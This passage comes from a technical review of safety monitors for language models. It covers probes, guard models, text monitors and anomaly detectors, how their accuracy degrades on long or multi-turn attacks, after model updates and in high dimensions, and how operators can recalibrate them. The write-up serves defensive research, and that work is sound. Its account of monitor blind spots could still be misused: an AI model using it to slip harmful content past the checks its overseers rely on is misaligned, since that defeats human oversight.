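Much of the pattern in the table reflects what each monitor was trained on. Meta built Llama Guard for harmful conversations, while the probe was trained on other datasets of injections and jailbreaks. When Fomin removed a whole attack category from the probe's training data instead of one dataset, the probe's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% on harmful requests, but only from 62.3% to 61.6% on indirect injections.

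The matched comparison is also easier than deployment, because Fomin set the probe's thresholds on the same benign datasets he used to measure false positives. An operator has to choose a threshold before new traffic arrives. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so a probe that still ranks prompts well can perform badly at the threshold its operator chose.

### Longer prompts and longer conversations

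Kramár and colleagues tested changes that a company can expect in its own traffic. They trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but deliberately excluded long prompts. They also prompted three Gemini models to act as text monitors on the same data, which covers requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
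|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 13.1% |

The rolling attention probe largely solved the problem of length, but it still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks. These attacks start innocently and become malicious over several turns, so the evidence may be spread too widely for a probe with a ten-token window. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% of multi-turn attacks. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations.

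Text monitors can also fail on long inputs. Flash-Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, which is much worse than the rolling probe, although the larger Flash model did well. The researchers' weighted error, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, was 2.0% for Flash, 2.6% for the rolling probe and 3.7% for Flash-Lite. Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models.

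Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the best monitors are uncertain. The percentages fit a test of 231 long attacks, of which the rolling probe would have missed 7 and Flash 14. They also suggest that the test included only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, so one extra false alarm would raise the false alarm rate on those conversations by 1.6 points.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to search for new probe designs. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe. The final design had a weighted error of 2.5%, about the same as the rolling probe's, and missed 4.8% of long attacks. It still missed 32% of multi-turn attacks, which the human-designed probes also had difficulty detecting.

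### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Another possible repair is to add a prompt that changes what the policy model is doing when the probe reads its activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the resulting activations of a GPT-4o model. This helped most when training data were scarce or when the test passages differed from the training data in language or format. Anthropic's suffix probe uses the same idea.

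David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the added text matters. They used 13 datasets, nine of them with malicious prompts, and left out one at a time. Some additions only asked the model to read the message carefully. Others asked it to start its response by classifying the input, with the classes labeled either "malicious" and "benign" or just "A" and "B". The software discards the addition after the probe has read the activation, so it doesn't affect the answer the user receives.

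The table shows the change relative to a probe with no added text, in percentage points, averaged over the nine datasets. The first three result columns cover AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last three cover the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Added instruction | Llama AUROC | Gemma AUROC | Qwen AUROC | Llama detection | Gemma detection | Qwen detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
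| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −9.1 | +17.3 | +4.7 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 | −8.4 | +17.6 | +4.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +19.6 | +24.2 | +4.5 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved the AUROC almost as much as the meaningful ones. Asking the model to classify seems to make its representations of malicious prompts from different sources more similar, whatever the classes are called. But the meaningless labels reduced detection on Llama at the strict threshold, so an operator should name the real classes.

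With the real classes, the probes' average detection rate at 1% false positives rose from 31% to 51% on Llama, from 18% to 42% on Gemma and from 30% to 35% on Qwen. The gains on Llama and Gemma are useful, but the probes still missed about half or more of the attacks on each model. Results at such a strict threshold are also noisy. On the password-extraction dataset, detection on Qwen fell from 14.9% to 0.5%.

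David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, and they tested only chat-style prompts, not tool calls or multi-turn conversations. They describe the extra computation as negligible because the model does not have to reread the prompt, but it must still process 29 more tokens. This adds about 7% to a 400-token exchange and much less to a long one.

### When the operator updates the policy model

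The meaning of the activations can change even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a probe reads only the first and flags anything above 2. The probe passes a safe prompt at (0, 1) and flags a harmful one at (4, 1).

If fine-tuning rotates the activations by 90 degrees, the prompts move to (−1, 0) and (−1, 4). The old probe gives both a score of −1, although the second number still separates them. If fine-tuning instead adds 3 to the first number, they move to (3, 1) and (7, 1). The harmful prompt still scores higher, so the AUROC is unchanged, but the safe prompt now triggers an alarm too.

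When a model is updated, the direction a probe relies on often rotates little enough in practice that the probe stays accurate. Tsatsos applied probes trained on one model to its distilled and instruction-tuned successors. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by at most 0.053.

A text monitor avoids this problem because its inputs are still text. But if it reads responses, a model update may make answers longer or change how refusals are worded, which can reduce the monitor's accuracy.

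Duan measured how often frozen probes fail on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or prompts that a model should refuse. Duan tested probes at six layers after twelve kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 combinations.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, did little harm to the probes. Only 1.9% lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, and none fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and pushed 14% of probes below 0.70. Merging LoRA's added weights into the model made no difference. Fine-tuning a quantized model did the most harm, with large losses in 54% of cases.

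The losses depended as much on the probe's subject as on the update. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had large losses, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Some updates trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may have changed the features those probes relied on.

In most cases, the updated models' activations still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan retrained 42 probes on those activations, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a small test, probes that read responses lost more AUROC than probes that read prompts (0.08 compared with 0.03). Duan didn't test a text monitor on the same updates, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy loss an operator would avoid by switching to one.

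### Predicting and repairing the damage

An operator with hundreds of probes may want to know which ones to check first. Duan trained models to predict the loss from facts known before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the average harmful and safe activations. For a type of update absent from the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past losses. For an unfamiliar policy model, the advantage shrank to 0.67 compared with 0.64, which is unsurprising with only two policy models to learn from.

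To repair a probe without new labels, Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that converts new activations into approximately the old ones. The original probe then reads the converted activation:

score = w · (A × h_new) + b

In a test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it. The test used a generous definition of repair, which required a probe to regain only half of its lost AUROC. Even so, the personal-information probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The operator must keep either the old model or its activations on a set of stored prompts.

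Even if a monitor's AUROC is restored, the monitor can be inaccurate if its threshold no longer fits. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the policy model without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 tests on public model updates, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 140,000 more false alarms per million exchanges.

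The AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of these tests, so every probe would have passed Duan's criteria. A modest shift in scores can raise the false positive rate without changing the AUROC. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations puts 15% of benign prompts above that threshold but leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged.

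Shire and Kim found that recalculating the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. Converting the activations with a matrix was less effective at restoring the false positive rate. The simplest kind of matrix preserved the AUROC but left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. An operator should therefore recalculate the threshold after every update, even if a realigned probe still seems to work.

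A new threshold cannot restore a ranking that the update has damaged. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that recalibrating a frozen probe brought only partial recovery after fine-tuning had compromised the model's safety training. For developers who use a probe's score as a training signal, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, and tries refitting the probe as the model changes. To check whether detection still works, an operator needs to rerun labelled harmful prompts as well as benign ones.

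### Guard models have blind spots too

An operator can keep the same guard model through every update to the policy model, but the guard still has to handle unfamiliar requests. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) ran three open guard models on 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, password extraction and ordinary prompts, then tested whether a separate model could predict which of a guard's decisions were wrong on a dataset it had not seen. Such predictions would help companies whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading user prompts.

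The last column shows how often the best version of the separate model, GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples, was right about the guard's decision. All figures are averages that weight each dataset equally.

| Guard model | Harmful missed | Safe flagged | Guard's accuracy | Accuracy of GPT-5.4's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% | 68% | 79% |
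| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 49% | 6% | 69% | 83% |

The guards missed about half of the harmful cases. Some of these misses may reflect different definitions of harm, since a guard built to detect harmful content wouldn't necessarily flag a polite request for a password. But the datasets are public, and a guard trained on some of them would perform better here than on new traffic.

Every guard decision is either "harmful" or "safe", so reversing the ones GPT-5.4 rejects would give a monitor with the accuracy in the last column. GPT-5.4 is therefore acting as a second text monitor, and the improvement shows what a much larger model with a few examples can add. But with Qwen3Guard, the most accurate version of the check improved results on only six of the 13 datasets.

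A small classifier that needed less compute took as input the guard's decision and a general-purpose embedding of the prompt. It was right 14 percentage points more often than Granite Guardian, but only 3 points more often than Qwen3Guard and 1 point more often than GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Such a classifier can thus catch many of a weak guard's errors but adds little to a stronger guard.

Fine-tuned models and embedding classifiers could also attach a probability to each prediction. On unfamiliar datasets, these probabilities were off by at least 20 percentage points on average, so a company could not use them to estimate its guard's error rate. They were more useful for ranking the guard's decisions. Faulkner and colleagues could keep the 38% to 52% of decisions, depending on the guard, that the best checker rated most likely to be correct, with 15% of those still wrong.

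## Why density estimation gets harder as dimensions are added

Probes and guard models lose accuracy on kinds of attack that were missing from their training data. An anomaly detector can be trained without examples of attacks, but it has to learn what normal traffic looks like. It usually does this by density estimation, which uses a sample of normal inputs to estimate how tightly such inputs are packed around each point. The detector then treats any input in a sparse region as an anomaly.

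A few thousand prompts are enough to estimate the density of three text statistics. Estimating the density is much harder for an embedding of 1,024 numbers or an activation of 4,096. Standard normal data show how much of the difficulty comes from dimension alone. In such data, every coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

### Normal data form a thin shell

The squared distance of a point from the mean is the sum of its squared coordinates:

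r² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

Each square averages 1 and has a variance of 2, so r² averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d). The distance r is therefore about √d, and its standard deviation stays near 0.7 as d grows. In 1,024 dimensions, points lie about 32 from the mean, and almost none are closer than 29 or farther than 35.

Distances between points also become more similar. With 10,000 other points in 1,024 dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 42 away and its farthest about 49. In two dimensions, the nearest would be a few hundredths away and the farthest about 5. A detector that compares distances to neighbours therefore has much smaller relative differences to use in the larger space.

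Ganguly and colleagues looked for this shell in the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts from Alpaca. The distances from the mean closely followed the distribution predicted for standard normal data in 1,024 dimensions, with an R² above 0.99 between measured and predicted quantiles. The predicted distribution is almost exactly a bell curve, so a high R² may show only that the distances were bell-shaped. The embeddings were not standard normal, and allowing for unequal variation between directions raised the AUROC for detecting toxic text from 0.733 to 0.944.

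A thin shell helps a detector when harmful inputs fall outside it, because an input at distance 36 from the mean is easy to distinguish from those in the shell. If harmful inputs lie inside the shell, the detector can't identify them by their distance from the mean.

### The densest point is not a typical one

For standard normal data, the density at distance r from the mean is given by:

log p(x) = −(d/2) × log(2π) − r²/2

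The density is highest at the mean. In 1,024 dimensions it is about 10²²² times as high there as at distance 32, yet a sample will practically never include a point near the mean. The reason is that probability is density times volume, and the volume of a thin shell grows as r^(d−1). The share of the data at distance r is proportional to:

r^(d−1) × e^(−r²/2)

This peaks at r = √(d − 1), just under 32. A biased coin gives a similar result. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but real sequences contain around 600. Information theorists call the set of these ordinary outcomes the typical set. A monitor that flags only improbable inputs would pass the sequence of 1,000 heads.

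Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found a similar failure in neural networks that estimate the density of images (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). They trained one such model, Glow, separately on two image collections and tested it on unfamiliar images. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
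|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model gave images of house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as the kind of image it was trained on. Two other types of density model made the same mistake. A model trained on house numbers correctly gave images of animals and vehicles a lower density.

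Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and compares its average negative log-density with H, the average for the training data:

flag the batch if |−(1/M) × Σ log p(x) − H| > ε

The test's limit, ε, comes from repeatedly drawing batches from held-out normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters when used with another model, trained on clothing, because the letters and the clothing had nearly identical densities. A monitor that judges each prompt separately has a batch size of one, which makes detection even harder.

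Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains the original failure. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that this explanation requires the process that produced CIFAR-10 to be capable of producing house numbers, if only rarely. Nobody would expect that process to produce one, even in an infinitely large sample. Zhang and colleagues instead blame estimation error, which would mean that the models give high density to images whose true density is zero. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attribute such errors to models like Glow learning how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows.

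A model can assign a high density to images that it never generates if those images occupy a tiny volume. For example, a region with a thousandth of the main region's probability but only a ten-thousandth of its volume has ten times the density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that this happens when the unfamiliar data are simpler and vary in fewer directions. Their detector accepts an input only if its density is high and the model allows for variation in many directions around it. *Resultant*, a 2024 paper on the same failure, still describes it as unresolved.

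A density score has limits that better estimation cannot remove. Zhang and colleagues prove that no score for a single input can detect every kind of unfamiliar data better than chance, even if it uses the true distribution of normal data. A score reduces a vector to one number, so different data can have the same scores. For example, a thousand copies of one prompt at distance 32 from the mean would all look typical.

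Density also depends on the units of measurement, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out. If a reversible function f converts a number x into another form, then:

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

Suppose prompts range from 10 to 10,000 characters and their density is proportional to 1/length. Measured in characters, the shortest prompts have 1,000 times the density of the longest, so a density detector would flag long prompts. Measured by the logarithm of length, all prompts have the same density, so the detector has no basis for flagging any. Even with only one dimension and the same information in both representations, the operator's choice between them changes which prompts count as unusual.

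Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality tests have this weakness too. Setting a lower limit on the distance from the mean, as well as the usual upper limit, is still an easy precaution against inputs that are suspiciously close to average.

### Estimating how the numbers vary together

Most simple anomaly detectors avoid estimating a density of arbitrary shape. They assume that normal data form one bell-shaped cloud and use the Mahalanobis distance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a set of uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance. If an input lies zᵢ from the mean along direction i, where normal data have variance vᵢ, then:

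D² = Σ zᵢ² / vᵢ

This gives the same distance as the matrix formula in AdaptiveGuard. To use it, the operator must estimate d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances. For an activation with d = 4,096 numbers, that is about 8.4 million parameters.

With too few examples, the estimated variances spread out even if the true ones are equal. If every true variance is 1, the estimates along the PCA directions range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² for n examples in d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.13 to 2.69. A squared deviation in the direction with the lowest estimate then counts 7.7 times as much as it should.

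The training data hide this problem, because the estimates fit their random quirks. The average D² on the training data is 4,096, exactly as theory predicts, but on new normal data it is:

d / (1 − d/n) = 4,096 / 0.59 ≈ 6,940

Measured by D, training examples lie about 64 from the mean and new ones about 83. A threshold that only 1% of training examples exceed would therefore flag almost every new input, harmless or not.

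Operators can prevent these false alarms with held-out calibration, estimating the covariance from one set of normal data and setting the threshold on another. AdaptiveGuard's threshold came from its training prompts, which may be one reason it flagged more ordinary prompts than intended.

Calibration corrects the false positive rate but not the distorted weights. With 10,000 examples, a shift in a random direction is about 23% smaller relative to the noise than with the true covariance. This reduction grows as the number of examples falls towards the number of dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the formula fails because the estimated variance in some directions is zero.

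Shrinkage makes the weights less extreme by pulling the estimated covariance matrix S towards a matrix with the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) × S + α × v̄ × I

Here v̄ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the pull. With α = 0.3, the estimates of 0.13 and 2.69 become 0.39 and 2.18, and the largest overweighting falls from 7.7 times to 2.6 times. With α = 1, the method ranks inputs by ordinary distance and ignores real differences in variance, which were clearly useful in Ganguly and colleagues' test. An operator can try several values of α and keep the one that gives held-out normal data the highest likelihood.

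Dividing normal data into clusters, each with its own covariance, makes the shortage worse. If an operator splits 10,000 examples into 50 equal clusters, each cluster has only 200 examples for estimating its own 8.4 million covariance parameters. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) warn in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that using more clusters makes each one more uniform but leaves fewer examples for estimating its covariance.

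### Estimating a density of any shape

A kernel density estimate does not assume a bell-shaped cloud. It estimates the density at a point from the normal examples within roughly a distance h. A large h blurs real detail, adding a squared error proportional to h⁴. A small h leaves few examples to count, adding an error proportional to 1/(n × h^d). The best compromise for a smooth density gives:

error ∝ n^(−4/(4+d))

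To halve the error, the operator has to multiply the number of examples by 2^((4+d)/4).

| Dimensions | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 11 times |
| 20 | 64 times |
| 100 | 67 million times |
| 1,024 | about 2 × 10⁷⁷ times |

A point in a high-dimensional space has no close neighbours. If data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube holding 1% of them must be 63% as wide as the whole in 10 dimensions and 95% as wide in 100. The average density over such a wide region is not a reliable estimate of the density at its centre.

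Density estimation on real representations is easier than the table implies, because most of their variation is in relatively few directions. The effective dimension measures how many. A common version, d₉₀, is the smallest number of PCA directions that together account for at least 90% of the variance. If four directions have variances of 60, 25, 10 and 5, the first two account for 85% and the first three for 95%, so d₉₀ is 3.

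Chen and colleagues measured d₉₀ after passing activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a longer vector (here, 16,384 numbers) with few non-zero entries. They also clustered similar safe examples and measured each cluster using only the features most often active in it.

| Policy model | d₉₀, all safe data | Median d₉₀ within a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 22 |
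| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 17.5 |

Some of the reduction comes from using fewer features, not from clustering. On GPT-OSS, restricting all the data to one shared set of features had already lowered d₉₀ to 18. On Qwen3, the same step lowered it only from 43 to 41, and most of the reduction came from measuring clusters separately.

At 20 dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, which is a lot but not unreasonable. Ganguly and colleagues reduce the problem in another way, by using 12 neighbour features. At 12 dimensions, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

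Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for a simpler detector, which measures an input's distance from the centre of its nearest cluster. The sampling error depends on how many features vary within a cluster, and only logarithmically on the vector's full length. The theorem assumes the autoencoder is given and does not bound clustering errors, so it covers only part of what an operator has to estimate.

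### Small signals among thousands of coordinates

Even with a perfectly known covariance, a detector that adds up deviations in every direction can miss a clear signal in one of them. For normal data, D² varies by about √(2d). A shift of δ standard deviations in one coordinate raises D² by δ² on average. It therefore moves D² by one unit of noise when:

δ = (2d)^(1/4)

| Dimensions | Noise in D² | Shift needed in one coordinate |
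|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 1,024 | 45 | 6.7 standard deviations |
| 4,096 | 91 | 9.5 standard deviations |

A signal only as large as the noise is still weak. In 4,096 dimensions, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch only about a tenth of inputs shifted by 9.5 standard deviations.

A low effective dimension does not solve this problem by itself, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same variance. A direction in which normal data barely vary therefore adds as much noise as the most variable one.

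Extra dimensions can help if the change is spread across them. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in every coordinate raises D² by 256 (2.8 units of noise) in 4,096 dimensions, but by only 1.25 (0.2 units) in 20 dimensions. A detector that uses whole activations is therefore better suited to broad changes, such as an unfamiliar format, than to a harmful request that resembles ordinary ones in most respects.

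Extra dimensions degrade a supervised linear probe much less because it is trained on labels that identify which direction matters. It can give the other coordinates weights near zero, so their noise hardly affects the score. Suppose harmful inputs differ from safe ones by 2.5 standard deviations in one of 4,096 coordinates. A probe with ideal weights has an AUROC of 0.96, while the Mahalanobis distance reaches only 0.52, barely better than chance.

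A real probe has to learn its weights, so adding dimensions can still make it less accurate. One simple design uses the difference between the average harmful activation and the average safe one as its weights. In the same example, it would reach an AUROC of about 0.82 with 1,000 labelled examples, half of them harmful, and 0.94 with 10,000. It estimates only about 4,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million, but it can miss a new kind of attack that shifts the activations in some other direction.

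### What dimension reduction can remove

Keeping only 20 of the 4,096 directions reduces the shift needed to match one unit of noise from 9.5 standard deviations to 2.5, if the signal is in one of those 20. Choosing the directions with PCA does not guarantee this, because PCA ranks them by how much normal data vary along them and uses no information about harm.

Suppose normal inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one direction and harmful inputs are shifted by 0.5, or 5 standard deviations. The direction's variance is only 0.01, so PCA would probably drop it in favour of directions that reflect subject or language. If it did, no detector reading the reduced data could recover the signal. If the operator instead kept all 4,096 directions, the shift would raise D² by only 0.3 of its standard deviations on normal inputs. With 20 directions that included the right one, it would raise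 D² by 4 standard deviations.

An operator can use known attacks to check which directions to keep, but the detector then depends partly on labelled examples of harm. In their theory, Chen and colleagues separate how accurately a detector models safe data from whether that model can distinguish unsafe data. The ability to distinguish unsafe data also depends on what those data look like, so it can't be determined from a low effective dimension alone.

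### The power of drift tests

Comparing batches of inputs averages out some of the noise, but high dimension still reduces a drift test's power, the probability that it detects a real change. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) challenges the common belief that MMD avoids this problem. The belief has some basis, since the accuracy of a sample estimate of MMD² does not depend on dimension. But the true value of MMD² can shrink towards zero as dimensions are added, which makes a real change harder to distinguish from no change.

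For normal data with variance σ² in every direction, a shift of Δ in the mean and a kernel width comparable to the median distance between points, they derive:

MMD² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / [e × σ² × (d + 2)]

A shift of one standard deviation in a single coordinate gives an MMD² of about 0.017 in 20 dimensions and 0.00009 in 4,096.

Some earlier experiments found little loss of power because the researchers shifted every coordinate, so each added dimension made the total change larger. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, constant as dimensions are added. Shifting only one coordinate by a fixed amount does this. When they held the divergence constant in simulations, power fell as dimensions were added.

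A more specialised test would not necessarily help. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove that, under fairly general conditions, MMD is as powerful in high dimensions as leading tests designed only to detect a shift in the mean. If the variance is the same in every direction, no such test can do better in large samples. Hotelling's test, which uses the Mahalanobis distance between two window averages, does worse when data are scarce. As the number of dimensions approaches the number of examples, its chance of detecting a real change falls towards its false-alarm rate, which is about 5% for a test run at the 5% level.

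Comparing the averages of two windows takes much less data than density estimation. Suppose one coordinate shifts by half a standard deviation, and the operator wants the squared distance between the averages to rise by three standard deviations of its noise. Each window then needs about 150 requests in 20 dimensions and 2,200 in 4,096, because the number of requests grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions. An operator who already knew which coordinate to test could detect the same shift at three standard errors with 72 requests per window.

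## How anomaly detectors perform on real embeddings and activations

An anomaly detector can fail because normal data is hard to model in high dimensions, or because harmful inputs look normal. Tests on real activations and embeddings help show which problem matters more in practice. Chen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on six policy models.

### Building a detector from safe responses

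The researchers collected about 206,000 safe examples for each model, including mathematics, coding and general-knowledge questions, ordinary instructions, and the safe parts of three safety benchmarks. They recorded the activation at the last token of the model's response, so their detectors can score a response only once it is complete.

Chen and colleagues then trained the sparse autoencoder that converts each activation into 16,384 features. Its training objective rewards reconstructing the activation accurately and penalises large features, which leaves most features at zero. On the four models where they tested different penalties, the autoencoders they chose averaged 48 to 227 non-zero features per response.

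The simpler of their two detectors, which can be called the frequency-mask detector, works in four steps:

1. Encode every safe response with the autoencoder.
2. Sort the responses into 50 to 200 clusters of similar responses, and calculate the average of each cluster, its centre.
3. Keep the 25 to 400 features that are most often non-zero across all the safe data.
4. For a new response, find the nearest centre and add up the differences from it over the kept features.

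If z is the new response's feature vector and μ is the nearest centre, the score is:

score = Σ |z(j) − μ(j)|, over the kept features j

With three kept features, a centre at (2, 0, 5) and a new response at (3, 1, 1), the score is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

The learned-mask detector chooses a separate set of features for each cluster. On four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster. Its score measures how badly the autoencoder then reconstructs the activation, because a response unlike the rest of its cluster should be harder to reconstruct.

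### Small gains over older methods

Chen and colleagues held back a fifth of the safe data and compared it with about 314,000 unsafe examples per model, drawn from harmful requests, hateful text and jailbreaks. The table gives averages for the five larger models, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.893 | 48% |
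| Gaussian mixture on activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Frequency mask | 0.904 | 47% |
| Learned mask | 0.909 | 62% |
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 94% |

The Gaussian mixture did about as well as the learned-mask detector without needing an autoencoder. The frequency-mask detector had a slightly higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance but caught no more unsafe examples at 5% false positives. If 100 in a million exchanges were harmful, the learned-mask detector would catch about 62 and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

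The probe's AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on every model, though its lead would probably shrink on new kinds of attack.

Labels also helped the anomaly detectors indirectly, because Chen and colleagues chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires labeled unsafe examples. These settings greatly affected performance. With 100 clusters on Qwen3 8B, the frequency-mask detector's AUROC was 0.378 when it kept 50 features and 0.915 when it kept 200. On Ministral 8B, its AUROC was 0.767 with 25 clusters, 0.914 with 50 and 0.768 with 100.

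The researchers tuned the older detectors in the same way, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. But an operator with only safe data has no obvious way to find good settings and would probably get worse results than those in the table.

### What happens with new harmless topics

A more serious problem appeared when Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe training data: everyday situations to complete and requests for help from an AI assistant. The frequency-mask detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector usually ranked unsafe examples as more normal than safe ones.

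| Policy model | AUROC with new topics | New harmless examples flagged | AUROC after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 92% | 0.986 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 73% | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 16% | 0.978 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 83% | 0.985 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.750 | 12% | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 62% | 0.962 |

The third column gives false positive rates at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe examples. If a product launch brought in similarly unfamiliar requests, most of them could set off an alarm on four of the six models.

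The new topics may not explain the whole fall in AUROC. At a threshold based only on familiar safe data, the detector caught 0% to 30% of unsafe examples in this test, compared with 26% to 68% in the main test. Adding harmless topics doesn't affect that threshold, so it can't change the share of unsafe examples caught. The shares probably differ because the main test averages three categories of unsafe data, while this one pools all the examples, which gives the largest category the most weight.

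### Repairing the detector with labels

The last column of the table shows the AUROC after Chen and colleagues calibrated the detector. They used labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, or roughly 3,100 and 540 examples, along with half of the held-back safe data. Each cluster c gets its own multiplier a and offset b, which turn the anomaly score s into a probability:

p(unsafe) = σ(a_c × s + b_c)

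Suppose a cluster of harmless stories scores 30 and a cluster of unsafe answers scores 15. A detector with a threshold of 20 flags the stories and misses the unsafe answers. If a logistic function instead converts each score to a probability of being unsafe, with a multiplier of 0.2 for both clusters and offsets of −8 for the stories and −1 for the unsafe answers, the stories get a probability of 12% and the unsafe answers 88%.

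The method works because unsafe examples and new harmless ones concentrate in different clusters. On every model, half of the unsafe examples fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell in one to three others. Scaling the scores separately for each cluster also corrects their unevenness across clusters. On Llama 3, the shared threshold flagged no safe examples in 71 of 98 clusters, but it flagged more than half of the safe examples in each of seven others.

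Calibration reduced false positives on the new topics to at most 4.1%. The calibrated learned-mask detector had a higher AUROC than the supervised probe on all six models.

The calibrated detector is better described as a supervised classifier with 100 to 400 adjustable numbers, although its clusters and features still come from safe data alone. It learns from examples of harm which clusters are dangerous, and it can even reverse the anomaly score. A negative multiplier means that responses closer to the centre of a cluster are more likely to be unsafe.

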